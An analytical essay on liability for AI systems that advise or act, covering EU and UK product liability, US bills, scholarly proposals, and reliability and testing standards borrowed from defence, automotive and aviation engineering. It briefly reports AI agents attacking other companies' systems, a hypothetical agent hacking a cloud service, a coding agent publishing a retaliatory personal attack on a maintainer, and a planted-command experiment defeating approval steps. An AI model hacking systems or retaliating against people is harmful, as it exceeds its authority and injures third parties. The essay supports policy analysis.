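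In Britain the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) expects it to cover AI mainly when the AI is part of a physical product. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car could use the Act more easily than a patient harmed by a prescription from a program on a server. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the Act.

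The European Union has gone further with Directive 2024/2853, which expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may limit this defence.

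The directive may create a distinction between advising and acting, though it does not mention one. Its preamble states that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken that position under the old rules in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer of advising software, unlike the developer of an acting system, might argue that a wrong suggestion is information too. The better reply is probably that the program that produced it is defective, as a broken thermometer would be.

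The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used purely for work, and loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a person in Heyneman's position in Europe could not recover under it. ActuIA points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand takes on a manufacturer's liability. The clinic would normally not be liable under these rules for merely using the developer's software, but it could be if it substantially modified it.

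Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there could not sue the developer under the directive, because a directive does not by itself allow one private party to sue another. The patient could ask the courts to read existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or claim compensation from the state. Software on the market before the deadline generally stays under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update may make it count as a new product.

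A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove causation in claims based on fault. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. The European Parliament is now divided over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### A careless act that costs a stranger money

Britain's highest court has considered what happens when a firm carries out an instruction carelessly and a stranger loses only money. In *Customs and Excise v Barclays Bank* (2006), Customs, the tax authority, obtained court orders freezing the accounts of two companies that owed it value added tax. Customs notified Barclays, which carelessly let the companies move more than £2 million out. Customs could not recover the money from the companies, so it sued the bank.

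The House of Lords held that Barclays owed Customs no duty of care. The bank had not volunteered to protect Customs, because it had to obey a court order, and Customs had not relied on the bank the way Hedley Byrne relied on Heller. A bank that deliberately ignores such an order can also be punished for contempt of court.

Barclays made payments that it should have stopped, rather than giving bad advice, and it knew who would lose money and roughly how much. The council in *Sharp* was liable although it knew no more than that about the Ministry. A bank that let an AI agent handle its payments would presumably owe Customs no greater duty of care than Barclays did, even if the agent missed every freezing order it received. The bank's regulator might punish it, but Customs would still bear the loss.

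The cloud provider in Alice's case could face the same obstacle. The Singapore group agreed that harm to the provider was foreseeable, but doubted that Company Y was close enough to the provider to owe it a duty, because the same reasoning would create a duty to the whole world. The provider would have a better claim if the agent had physically damaged its servers than if the agent had only kept paying customers away for a night.

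## Proposals for a stricter standard, and the case against them

If Alice's agent breaks into the cloud service even though its developer, Company Y and Alice all took reasonable care, negligence law leaves the victims to bear their own losses. Alice's case is invented, but in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). AI companies have since disclosed that their models hacked other systems, including government websites. These incidents have revived an older argument among lawyers and economists about whether anyone should have to pay for harm that reasonable care did not prevent.

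### Keeping negligence but changing what it asks

Herbosch thinks existing law should be refined rather than replaced. He objects to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. Courts already decide medical cases where nobody can be sure better treatment would have saved the patient, so they can handle similar doubts about software. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he finds distinctive problems only in complex systems and in systems that benefit people other than their users.

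Courts can apply this approach without waiting for a legislature. But refinements such as treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect do not help someone injured by a well-made agent. Herbosch also limits his argument to systems that perform specific tasks, so it applies better to the clinic's software than to a general agent that hacks a server to book a class.

Many laws depend on what somebody intended, and in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI systems have no intentions in the human sense. A human assistant who hacked the cloud service for Alice would be committing a crime, but when an AI agent does it, there may be nobody to convict. Ayres and Balkin would use objective standards instead, under which a court could ask whether the conduct was reasonable or treat the software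 as if it intended the foreseeable results. They add that a firm should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a person with a program.

That principle would help the patient with arthritis, because the clinic would be liable for the missed letter as if a doctor it employed had carelessly overlooked it. The proposal is less convincing for serious crimes. A prison sentence normally requires a guilty mind, and pretending a program had one does not show that any of its makers did.

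Ryan Abbott, another law professor, would also judge what the machine did, but as an alternative to strict liability. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), he proposes that if a manufacturer can show that a machine doing a person's job is safer than a reasonable person, the manufacturer should be liable only when the machine does something a reasonable person would not have done.

Suppose doctors who handle prescription renewals by themselves cause ten bleeds, six of them through carelessness, and pay for only those six. If software doing the same work caused seven bleeds, strict liability would make its developer pay for all seven. The developer would pay for more bleeds than the doctors did, even though the software caused fewer. Abbott fears that this would delay machines that save lives. He expects that once machines are clearly safer, courts will judge people by what a machine would have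 done.

One reply is that four of the doctors' patients received no compensation, and strict liability costs more partly because it compensates people like them. A legislature could also remove the software's disadvantage by making clinics strictly liable for bad renewals whether a doctor or a program approved them. And Abbott's rule is not always lenient. A careful doctor would have read the hospital's letter, so the developer would be liable for the naproxen renewal even if the patient could not identify any test the developer should have run.

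### Yao's "Reasonable Agent"

Yao would define reasonable care by the features that an agent's developer must build. Yao distinguishes three types of interaction. In pure tool use, a person controls each step, as with a search engine, and ordinary product liability applies. In collaborative planning, either the person sets a goal and the agent works out how to reach it, or the AI recommends an action and the person carries it out. In autonomous drift, the agent changes its goal or course without checking with the user.

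To sort a harmful step into one of these types, a court would use the interaction log to answer four questions:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Do the recorded subgoals and actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions and its declared capabilities?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's ordinary environment.

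An unauthorised step that served the user's goal counts as collaborative planning, and liability depends on who controlled the method. If nothing in the log connects the step to the goal, it counts as drift, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. High-risk steps require confirmation in either case.

The "Reasonable Agent" standard has four requirements. The agent must describe any high-risk step and obtain approval before taking it. When it recommends something, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is. During long tasks, it must check that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The developer or deployer must keep logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A user who knowingly switches on a fully autonomous mode may recover less, but Yao would not let that choice excuse an agent that defames someone else.

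A judge could apply this standard without understanding machine learning, because it only requires checking whether an approval step exists. But Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed that an approval step can do little good. Yao accepts that users may come to confirm requests out of habit and that the requirements need to be tested to see whether they work.

The sorting rule is also hard to apply to one of Yao's own cases. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog. If the attack was a way to get the code accepted, it was an unauthorised means to the operator's goal. If it was retaliation, it was drift, and the developer would be strictly liable. Yao considers it closer to drift. But this distinction makes liability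 depend on something very like the agent's intention, which Ayres and Balkin wanted to keep out of the law.

### Harm that careful firms still cause

Negligence law controls how carefully a firm does something, but not how much of it the firm does. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) why this is a problem even when courts judge precautions perfectly.

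Suppose the clinic's doctors catch only 5% of errors, so it can reasonably stop having them check renewals, and the clinic has bought the upgrade that halves the software's mistakes. The software will still send 50 wrong renewals a year. On average, these cause half a bleed, at a cost of $150,000, or $7.50 for each of the 20,000 renewals. Because the clinic has been careful, it owes nobody this money. If automatic renewal is worth only $5 to a patient, the service does more harm than good (ignoring, for simplicity, the harm from other ways of renewing), but the clinic has no reason to cut back. Strict liability would make the clinic pay the $7.50, so it would have to raise its fee, send the riskiest drugs back to a doctor or handle fewer renewals.

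Courts can deal with part of this problem through negligence law, for instance by finding that a firm was careless to automate renewals of blood thinners. But they rarely ask whether a firm should have served fewer people.

Strict liability is not a higher standard of care, because a clinic would still skip any upgrade that cost more than the harm it prevented. But it can encourage precautions that no court would think to require, including cheap ones that a claimant's lawyer would never discover.

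### Innovation and victims who could protect themselves

The most common objection is that liability slows innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that two AI bills, including one that would let people sue over AI as a defective product, would set back American AI and the economy. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas has argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), the law professor Gabriel Weil replies that a federal ban on state AI rules, which Frazier supports, could leave companies accountable to nobody.

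A firm that cannot make a profit after paying for the injuries it causes may be doing more harm than good, so liability is not necessarily a bad rule just because it would stop some products. The objection is stronger when much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the firm. Suppose each automatic renewal is worth $5 to the patient and also saves health insurers $4 by preventing missed doses. The renewals are then worth $9 each and cause $7.50 of harm, but a strictly liable clinic would stop offering them because it can charge patients only $5. Herbosch's concern about systems that benefit third parties applies here.

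Strict liability can also give victims less reason to protect themselves. A patient who expects full compensation has less reason to tell the software about a new medicine, at least if she thinks only about money. Courts can reduce the damages of careless claimants, but this has the same limitation as negligence law for firms. It encourages people to use a risky service carefully, but not to use it less often.

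This objection is stronger for advice, because someone who knows that a tool is unreliable can check its answers, refuse to use it or pay less for it. A stranger whose server an agent attacks has none of these options. The economic case for strict liability therefore fits many acting systems better than advising ones, but it can apply to advice too. If a doctor follows a bad suggestion from software, the patient is as helpless as if the software had sent the prescription itself. On this argument, strict liability should depend on whether the victim chose the system and could have guarded against its mistakes.

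### Disasters too large to pay for

Weil is the best-known advocate of strict liability for advanced AI. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing such AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law calls these activities abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. The clinic's software would probably not qualify. Driving kills far more people than blasting, but it is too common to count as abnormally dangerous, and the use of AI agents may soon be too common as well. The comparison fits the most powerful models better, because few companies develop them.

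Even strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million a year. But a developer worth $10 billion can pay for only a tenth of the disaster, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year.

Weil would respond by requiring insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities and by allowing punitive damages for uninsurable risks, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. People could claim these damages after a "nearly catastrophic" accident (Filan, 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*). If smaller accidents with the same cause happened about once every 100 years, adding $900 million to the damages for each would make up the missing $9 million a year.

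A court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Experts on AI disagree enormously about such probabilities, and the damages would vary in proportion to the estimate. Insurers face the same problem when they set premiums. Douglas writes in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that insurers are also struggling with foreseeability and causation when AI behaves unexpectedly. Under strict liability, they would not have to predict whether a court will find carelessness, but they would still have to predict the accidents.

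Insurance can't replace liability either. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticise the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose on others. A firm that owes its victims nothing has little reason to insure against their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) considers liability, immunity and a third possibility, a fund that compensates victims without requiring proof of fault. Victims would probably be paid sooner, but if every developer contributed the same amount, none would save money by making its agents safer.

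The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has published a model bill that would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced models. The institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the company holds the evidence about design, training and safety. This is a good reason to make companies disclose evidence, as the new EU directive does, but less clearly a reason to make careful companies pay. A companion bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would declare such models products under state law, which would settle the question the judge in *Garcia* faced.

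The institute's main example of a disaster is an AI model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. That model would only be advising, since a person would have to build and use the weapon. The bill is therefore stricter because of the scale of the danger, not because the system acts.

### Four proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several rules on liability for AI, and they differ over whom to protect as well as how strict to be:

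| Proposal | Whom it would make responsible | Standard | Does it cover advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Mostly reasonable care, with strict liability for unreasonably dangerous defects | Yes |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Reasonable safeguards for developers, recklessness for operators | No |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers of agents that harm third parties | Liability despite reasonable care | Not as such |
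| AI AGENT Act | Providers of consumer agents, and online platforms | Duties of loyalty and security towards users, and fair access to platforms | Only when an agent gives it |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill, which Reason attacked, covers software that makes decisions or helps people make them. Bexis (2025) identifies four grounds for a claim: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, a broken express promise, and a defect that makes the system unreasonably dangerous. The bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, the category where Herbosch would put poor training data. But according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a court could infer a design defect from the kind of accident, without proof of a specific fault.

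The bill would do less about deployers. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, they would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. A clinic that stopped its doctors from reviewing renewals might have done neither, even though that decision turned its advising system into an acting one. The patient would then have to rely on state negligence law to sue the clinic.

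Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would amend the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Hawley had earlier promised liability for "reckless design", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The announced bill appears stricter. According to 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to build reasonable safeguards. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

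This is close to ordinary negligence for a civil claim, but it is severe for a crime, because an executive could be guilty without having wanted or expected a break-in. The bill could help the cloud provider in Alice's case, whose negligence claim might fail because it lost only money. The existing hacking law allows some victims to sue for the cost of repairs and interruptions, and the bill would let them sue the developer.

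Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), who would be responsible for the harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This proposal comes closest to a special rule for acting systems, and it suits the economic argument because third parties did not choose the agent and usually can't supervise it. But agents and acting systems are not quite the same, because an agent may stop for approval before every payment, and the clinic's renewal software can act without being much of an agent.

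Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in mid-2026, is mainly about competition. It would give users a right to have an agent deal with online platforms for them, and require platforms to give agents access on fair terms. In return, an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", according to Warner's summary (2026). A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put the other person's interests first. A shopping agent could breach such a duty by steering its user towards retailers that pay its developer a commission.

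A duty of loyalty would not have saved Heyneman from the Davos sponsorship, since nothing suggests that his agent was serving anyone else. Two other requirements in the bill, reported by The Regulatory Review, might have helped him more. Users would have to authorise agents in a documented, limited and revocable way, and agents' actions would have to be recorded. But the bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out, so a court would still have to decide whether he owed the money. A duty of loyalty to users would also do little for the strangers whom Trahan's draft is meant to protect.

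Congress has not passed any of these bills, and like the RISE Act, they will lapse in January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley would need a new partner for the AI LEAD Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were also working on a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the draft could displace state liability rules such as California's AB 316.

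### The White House's preference for existing law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Republican senators at a hearing that month mostly shared the administration's worry that regulation would help China overtake the United States, Roll Call reports. But the White House also persuaded AI companies to sign voluntary safety commitments, and in October its new AI task force told them to report incidents and repair any harm, according to Stanciuc.

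Bessent's principle sounds like strict liability, but the law he wants to rely on usually requires proof of carelessness or a defect. At the hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm agreed with the administration that the common law is flexible enough to deal with new technology. But he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, and warned that hacking laws may be hard to apply because prosecutors must prove intent.

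Weil goes further, warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and "no one could be liable under current law". That is true of some cases, but a developer that carelessly releases an agent can already be liable for the injuries it causes. Existing law may still provide no remedy when everyone was careful, when a statute requires intent, or when a stranger has lost only money. Trahan's draft addresses the first gap for agents, and the Hawley and Murphy bill addresses the other two for hacking.

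## Calculating how reliable an acting system must be

Liability rules set the damages owed for errors after someone is hurt. A clinic that wants its software to send prescription renewals by itself also has to decide beforehand how many errors it can accept. One sensible minimum is that patients should be no worse off than when a doctor reviewed the software's suggestions. The clinic can calculate the error rate that meets this minimum from three measurements. The calculation below illustrates this with invented figures, and no statute or safety standard prescribes it.

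### The break-even error rate

Let e be the share of the software's suggestions that are wrong, and let c be the doctor's catch rate. Let h be the share of correct suggestions that the doctor spoils, for instance by refusing a renewal that the patient needs. After the review, two kinds of error remain: wrong suggestions that the doctor missed, and right ones that he spoiled. If the software acts alone, all its errors go out. To leave no more errors than before, its error rate must therefore be no higher than

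e(1 − c) + (1 − e)h

Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 20 errors:

| Catch rate (c) | Correct suggestions spoiled (h) | Errors left after review | Error rate at which acting breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 8 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0% | 18 | 1.8% |
| 60% | 1% | 17.8 | 1.78% |

In the first row, the software must become two and a half times as reliable before it can act. In the second, it needs hardly any improvement because the doctor stops very few errors. The third row requires almost as little improvement because the doctor stops 12 errors but adds 9.8 of his own. If he turned more than about 1.2% of the correct suggestions into errors, he would add more errors than he stopped, and the clinic would have fewer errors if the same software acted without him.

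If doctors catch between a fifth and a half of the errors, as the experiments suggested, and introduce no new ones, the break-even rate is between 1% and 1.6%.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy, because a person who reviews an agent's output can catch its failures. It points out that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. That is right if the person catches most of the failures. If the person catches only a tenth of them, 9% of tasks still fail, and it may be sensible to stop using the agent for advice as well.

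Under this calculation, the worse a clinic's review is, the more easily the clinic can justify removing it. A clinic that gives its doctors four seconds for each renewal, for example, will measure a low catch rate. The comparison should therefore be with the review that a reasonable clinic would provide. The minimum can also be too strict. A patient in rural Utah who can't get an appointment may have to choose between the chatbot and running out of tablets, and software with an error rate above 0.8% could still leave her better off.

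### Errors that do different amounts of harm

In the third row of the table, a needless refusal counts as one error, the same as a renewal that causes a bleed. If a refusal usually means a phone call and a day's delay, it might do a tenth as much harm. The 9.8 spoiled suggestions then count as roughly one wrong renewal, and the break-even rate falls from 1.78% to about 0.9%. The right weight depends on the drug, since a patient who goes without a blood thinner may have a stroke.

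Severity by itself does not change the break-even rate, because if every error became ten times as harmful, the harm would rise tenfold with or without the doctor. But doctors may catch serious errors more often than trivial ones. Suppose four of the 20 wrong renewals could cause serious bleeding, and the doctor stops all four and eight of the others. His catch rate is still 60%. Software that acts at the break-even rate of 0.8%, with the same mixture of errors, would send 1.6 dangerous renewals in every 1,000, whereas the doctor would let none through. The clinic should therefore calculate a separate break-even rate for each grade of harm. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

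An acting system can be allowed more errors if someone can undo some of them in time. Suppose that each night the clinic checks the day's renewals against newly arrived hospital letters and cancels a quarter of the wrong ones before patients collect their tablets. The software could then have an error rate of about 1.1% instead of 0.8%, but only if the overnight check is new. If the clinic already ran the check when the doctor was reviewing renewals, it protected patients then too, so the limit stays at 0.8%. A bank transfer or a file deletion may be impossible to reverse by the next morning.

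### Ten times as many renewals

If the clinic did not have to wait for a doctor, it might handle 10,000 renewals in the time that 1,000 used to take. At an error rate of 0.8%, it would send 80 wrong renewals instead of 8. To keep the total at 8, the software would need an error rate of 0.08%.

Whether the clinic should hold the risk of each renewal or the total harm constant depends on where the other 9,000 renewals come from. If doctors elsewhere used to handle them equally well, the number of errors across all clinics has not changed. If the patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine, the total rises, but each new patient benefits and faces the same risk as the old ones did. Holding the total constant would then mean turning patients away just to keep the number of errors from rising.

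A limit on the total makes more sense when the people at risk get nothing in return. If a company runs ten times as many booking agents, owners of servers that those agents might attack face ten times the risk. A limit on the total also makes sense when harm grows faster than the number of errors, as when a hospital has room for eight emergency patients but not eighty.

Safety engineers use both measures. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, defines how likely an accident is separately for a single item and for a whole fleet. An "occasional" accident is likely to happen sometime in the life of one item and will happen several times across the fleet. European aviation guidance uses the fleet measure for the worst failures. According to the training firm Sassofia (2024), a failure is "extremely improbable" if engineers do not expect it during the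 entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type.

### The same mistake everywhere

A thousand doctors make different mistakes on different days, but if an update stops the software from reading one hospital's letters, every clinic that uses it makes the same mistake until someone notices. An error rate of 0.8% could come from errors scattered at random, or from software that gets every renewal wrong on one day in 125 and none on the other days, if it handles the same number each day. The bad day is easier to spot and fix than a thousand scattered errors, but only if somebody is watching and can stop the system quickly. One precaution is to have doctors review the first few hundred renewals after each update.

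Repeated mistakes also limit what a clinic can gain by replacing the doctor with a second AI system. If two systems each get 2% of renewals wrong, and their errors are independent, both will get the same renewal wrong only 0.04% of the time. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents that used the same model often failed together, so multiplying their error rates understates the risk. If the second system misses half of the first one's errors, ten wrong renewals in 1,000 get through, compared with eight for a doctor who catches 60% of the errors.

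### Twenty steps in a row

The clinic's software makes one decision about each renewal, but an AI agent that books a trip may take twenty steps. If each step goes right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty go right is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 0.82, so the agent makes a mistake in almost one task in five. To make mistakes in only 0.8% of tasks, it would need an error rate of about 0.04% at each step, or one error in 2,500 steps.

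This result is close to the worst case. A confusing task may cause several errors, so the same number of errors spoils fewer tasks. With a 1% error rate at each of twenty steps, the share of tasks with an error could be anywhere from 1%, if the same tasks go wrong at every step, to 20%, if no task goes wrong twice. An agent may also notice and correct a mistake.

Many errors do no damage until the agent does something it can't undo. If it misreads a date at step three, nobody loses money until it makes the payment at step twenty. An approval step just before the payment therefore gives the user a chance to catch errors from all nineteen earlier steps, including the misread date if the approval screen shows it.

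### How much testing is enough

A developer that claims an error rate below 0.8% has to test enough renewals to show it. If the true error rate were p, the chance of passing N independent tests without an error would be (1 − p) to the power N. When N is large enough to bring that chance down to 5%, a test run with no errors lets the developer say with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. The statistical rule of three puts that N at about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

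To show that a system meets a target error rate of 0.8%, the developer needs about 375 tests without an error. For a target of 0.08%, it needs about 3,750. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that a firm that lets an agent act after ten clean approvals in a row can't rule out an error rate of 25.9%. Even if Utah's chatbot got one renewal right for each of the 250 patients in the pilot's first phase, the state could be confident only that the chatbot's error rate was below about 1.2%.

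A clean record during a period of review may also be due to the reviewer. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that if a person was rejecting the bad cases, the remaining successes measure how the agent performs under review, while the firm needs to know how it will perform without review. The clinic should therefore count all the software's errors, including those the doctor corrects. It should also have someone check a sample against the full record, not just the software's summary.

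Requiring a perfect record would reject many good systems. Software with a true error rate of 0.4%, half the limit, would have only about a 22% chance of completing 375 renewals without an error. The developer can allow for a few errors by testing more. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated control systems, shows that demonstrating a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

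*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends limiting both the chance of passing a bad system and the chance of failing a good one. The clinic could test about 2,400 renewals and pass the software if it makes no more than 12 errors. Software with an error rate of 0.8% would pass about 5% of the time, and software with an error rate of 0.4% would pass about 80% of the time.

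The developer must also choose the number of tests in advance. If it keeps testing until it gets 375 clean results in a row, bad software will eventually pass. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a way to decide during testing when to stop. After each test, the method updates an upper limit on the probability that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure, and testing can end once that limit is low enough. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the inputs are independent and all come from the same distribution. When a hospital changes the layout of its letters, the clinic's inputs no longer come from the distribution the developer tested.

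### Grading software by what it controls

The Department of Defense does not ask engineers to prove an error rate for software. Its standard states that the probability of a software failure "cannot be based on historical data", because most software is specific to one application. A military handbook quoted in a presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, is more cautious and requires engineers who have no supporting analysis to assume that the software will fail every time.

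Engineers instead grade each software function by how bad an accident could be and how much control the software has. The grade runs from 1, which demands the most work, to 5, which demands none:

| Control category | What the software does | Accident could kill | Accident could partly disable someone for life | Negligible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Acts, with no planned way to detect the error and step in | 1 | 1 | 4 |
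| Semi-autonomous | Acts but leaves time for a safeguard, or gives a warning that someone must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that affects safety | 5 | 5 | 5 |

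The clinic's software is roughly "influential" when it only suggests renewals, because no prescription goes out unless the doctor acts. It is roughly "semi-autonomous" when the doctor has until six o'clock to veto a renewal, and "autonomous" when it sends renewals with no planned check afterwards. Because a wrong renewal can kill, the software moves from grade 3 to grade 1 when it goes from suggesting renewals to sending them. At grade 3, engineers must analyse the requirements and architecture and run in-depth safety tests. At grade 1, they must also analyse the detailed design and the code. If the worst outcome were negligible, the software would be grade 4 whether it suggested renewals or sent them.

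Software that only displays information can still fall into a strict category. If an accident will happen unless someone responds to a warning immediately, the warning system is classed as semi-autonomous, as is software that acts but leaves time for a safeguard. A doctor who relies on software to flag dangerous drug combinations is in a similar position, although he usually has more time to respond.

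The categories are still in use. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended version from September 2023 as current. The U.S. Air Force (2026) issued an instruction in May that keeps the five categories but gives them letters instead of numbers.

### Whether the driver can take over

Carmakers grade hazards in a similar way under ISO 26262, the international standard on failures in cars' electronic systems. Engineers rate the severity of the possible injuries from S1 to S3 and the driver's exposure to situations where the failure would be dangerous from E1 to E4. They also rate controllability, meaning how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm, from C1 (simple) to C3 (difficult or impossible). The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the strictest. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated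 Vehicles* (2018) gives the shortcut of adding the three numbers. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D.

A hazard with the highest severity and exposure (S3 and E4) is ASIL B if drivers can easily control it and ASIL D if they can't. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) applied the scheme to a system that keeps a car in its lane. It rated a sudden loss of the system as ASIL B if an attentive driver was supervising, and as ASIL D if the car was driving itself.

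They also gave it a D if the driver was supposed to be supervising but was not paying attention, because they thought carmakers should expect such misuse. On the same reasoning, a clinic should not get a lower grade because a doctor signs off on renewals, if that doctor signs forty without reading them. Brewer and colleagues gave one hazard, the system actively steering the car out of its lane, a D at every level of automation, even with an attentive driver, presumably because the driver would have too little time to react.

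Human supervision counts for much less under the standard than in the break-even calculation. Under the standard's suggested thresholds, a harm is rated C1 if at least 99% of drivers could usually avoid it, and C3, the worst class, if fewer than 90% could. A doctor who catches 60% of errors would already fall in C3, so removing him would not change the rating. The comparison is rough because a driver can feel the car drifting, while a wrong renewal looks like any other.

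In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) object that engineers can't directly apply a rating for drivers to a driverless car. They would measure how reliably the car switches to a backup system and reaches a safe state in time, using the lower end of the statistical range instead of the average success rate. They would also compare the designers' claims with what the car can do in a particular scene, since it can't pull over if something is blocking the hard shoulder.

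The clinic could send difficult renewals to a doctor as a backup. Suppose the software passes on the 100 renewals in 1,000 that it rates least certain, and these contain 15 of its 20 errors. Suppose also that the doctor, with a tenth of the work, takes more care and catches 80% of those errors. Three get through, along with the five in renewals the software sent out itself. The total of eight is the same as when the doctor reviewed everything and caught 60% of the errors, even though the software has not improved. The design works only if the software can identify the renewals it is likely to get wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were better at this on one of their two benchmarks but not on the other.

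### One in a billion

Aviation has the best-known reliability target. According to another guide from Sassofia (2024), a failure that would be catastrophic for an aircraft must occur no more than once in a billion flight hours on average. Less serious failures are allowed to occur more often.

To derive the figure, engineers started with the accident record. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, so engineers aimed to keep serious accidents from system failures below one per 10 million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, they then assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 potential failures that could cause a fatal accident, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

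Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by flying. The rule of three would require three billion hours without the failure, which would take 5,000 aircraft 200 years if each flew 3,000 hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If each of three computers fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour once in a billion hours. Designers also have to assume that any single part could fail on any flight, however unlikely that is. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current American guidance, adds advice on common causes, which can disable several parts together, so their failure rates can't simply be multiplied.

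The 2024 guidance also emphasises that manufacturers should document how long pilots take to respond to failures. Congress called for this after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of faulty data from a single sensor. Boeing had accepted software that depended on one sensor because it overestimated the pilots' catch rate, assuming they would quickly recognise and counteract the problem.

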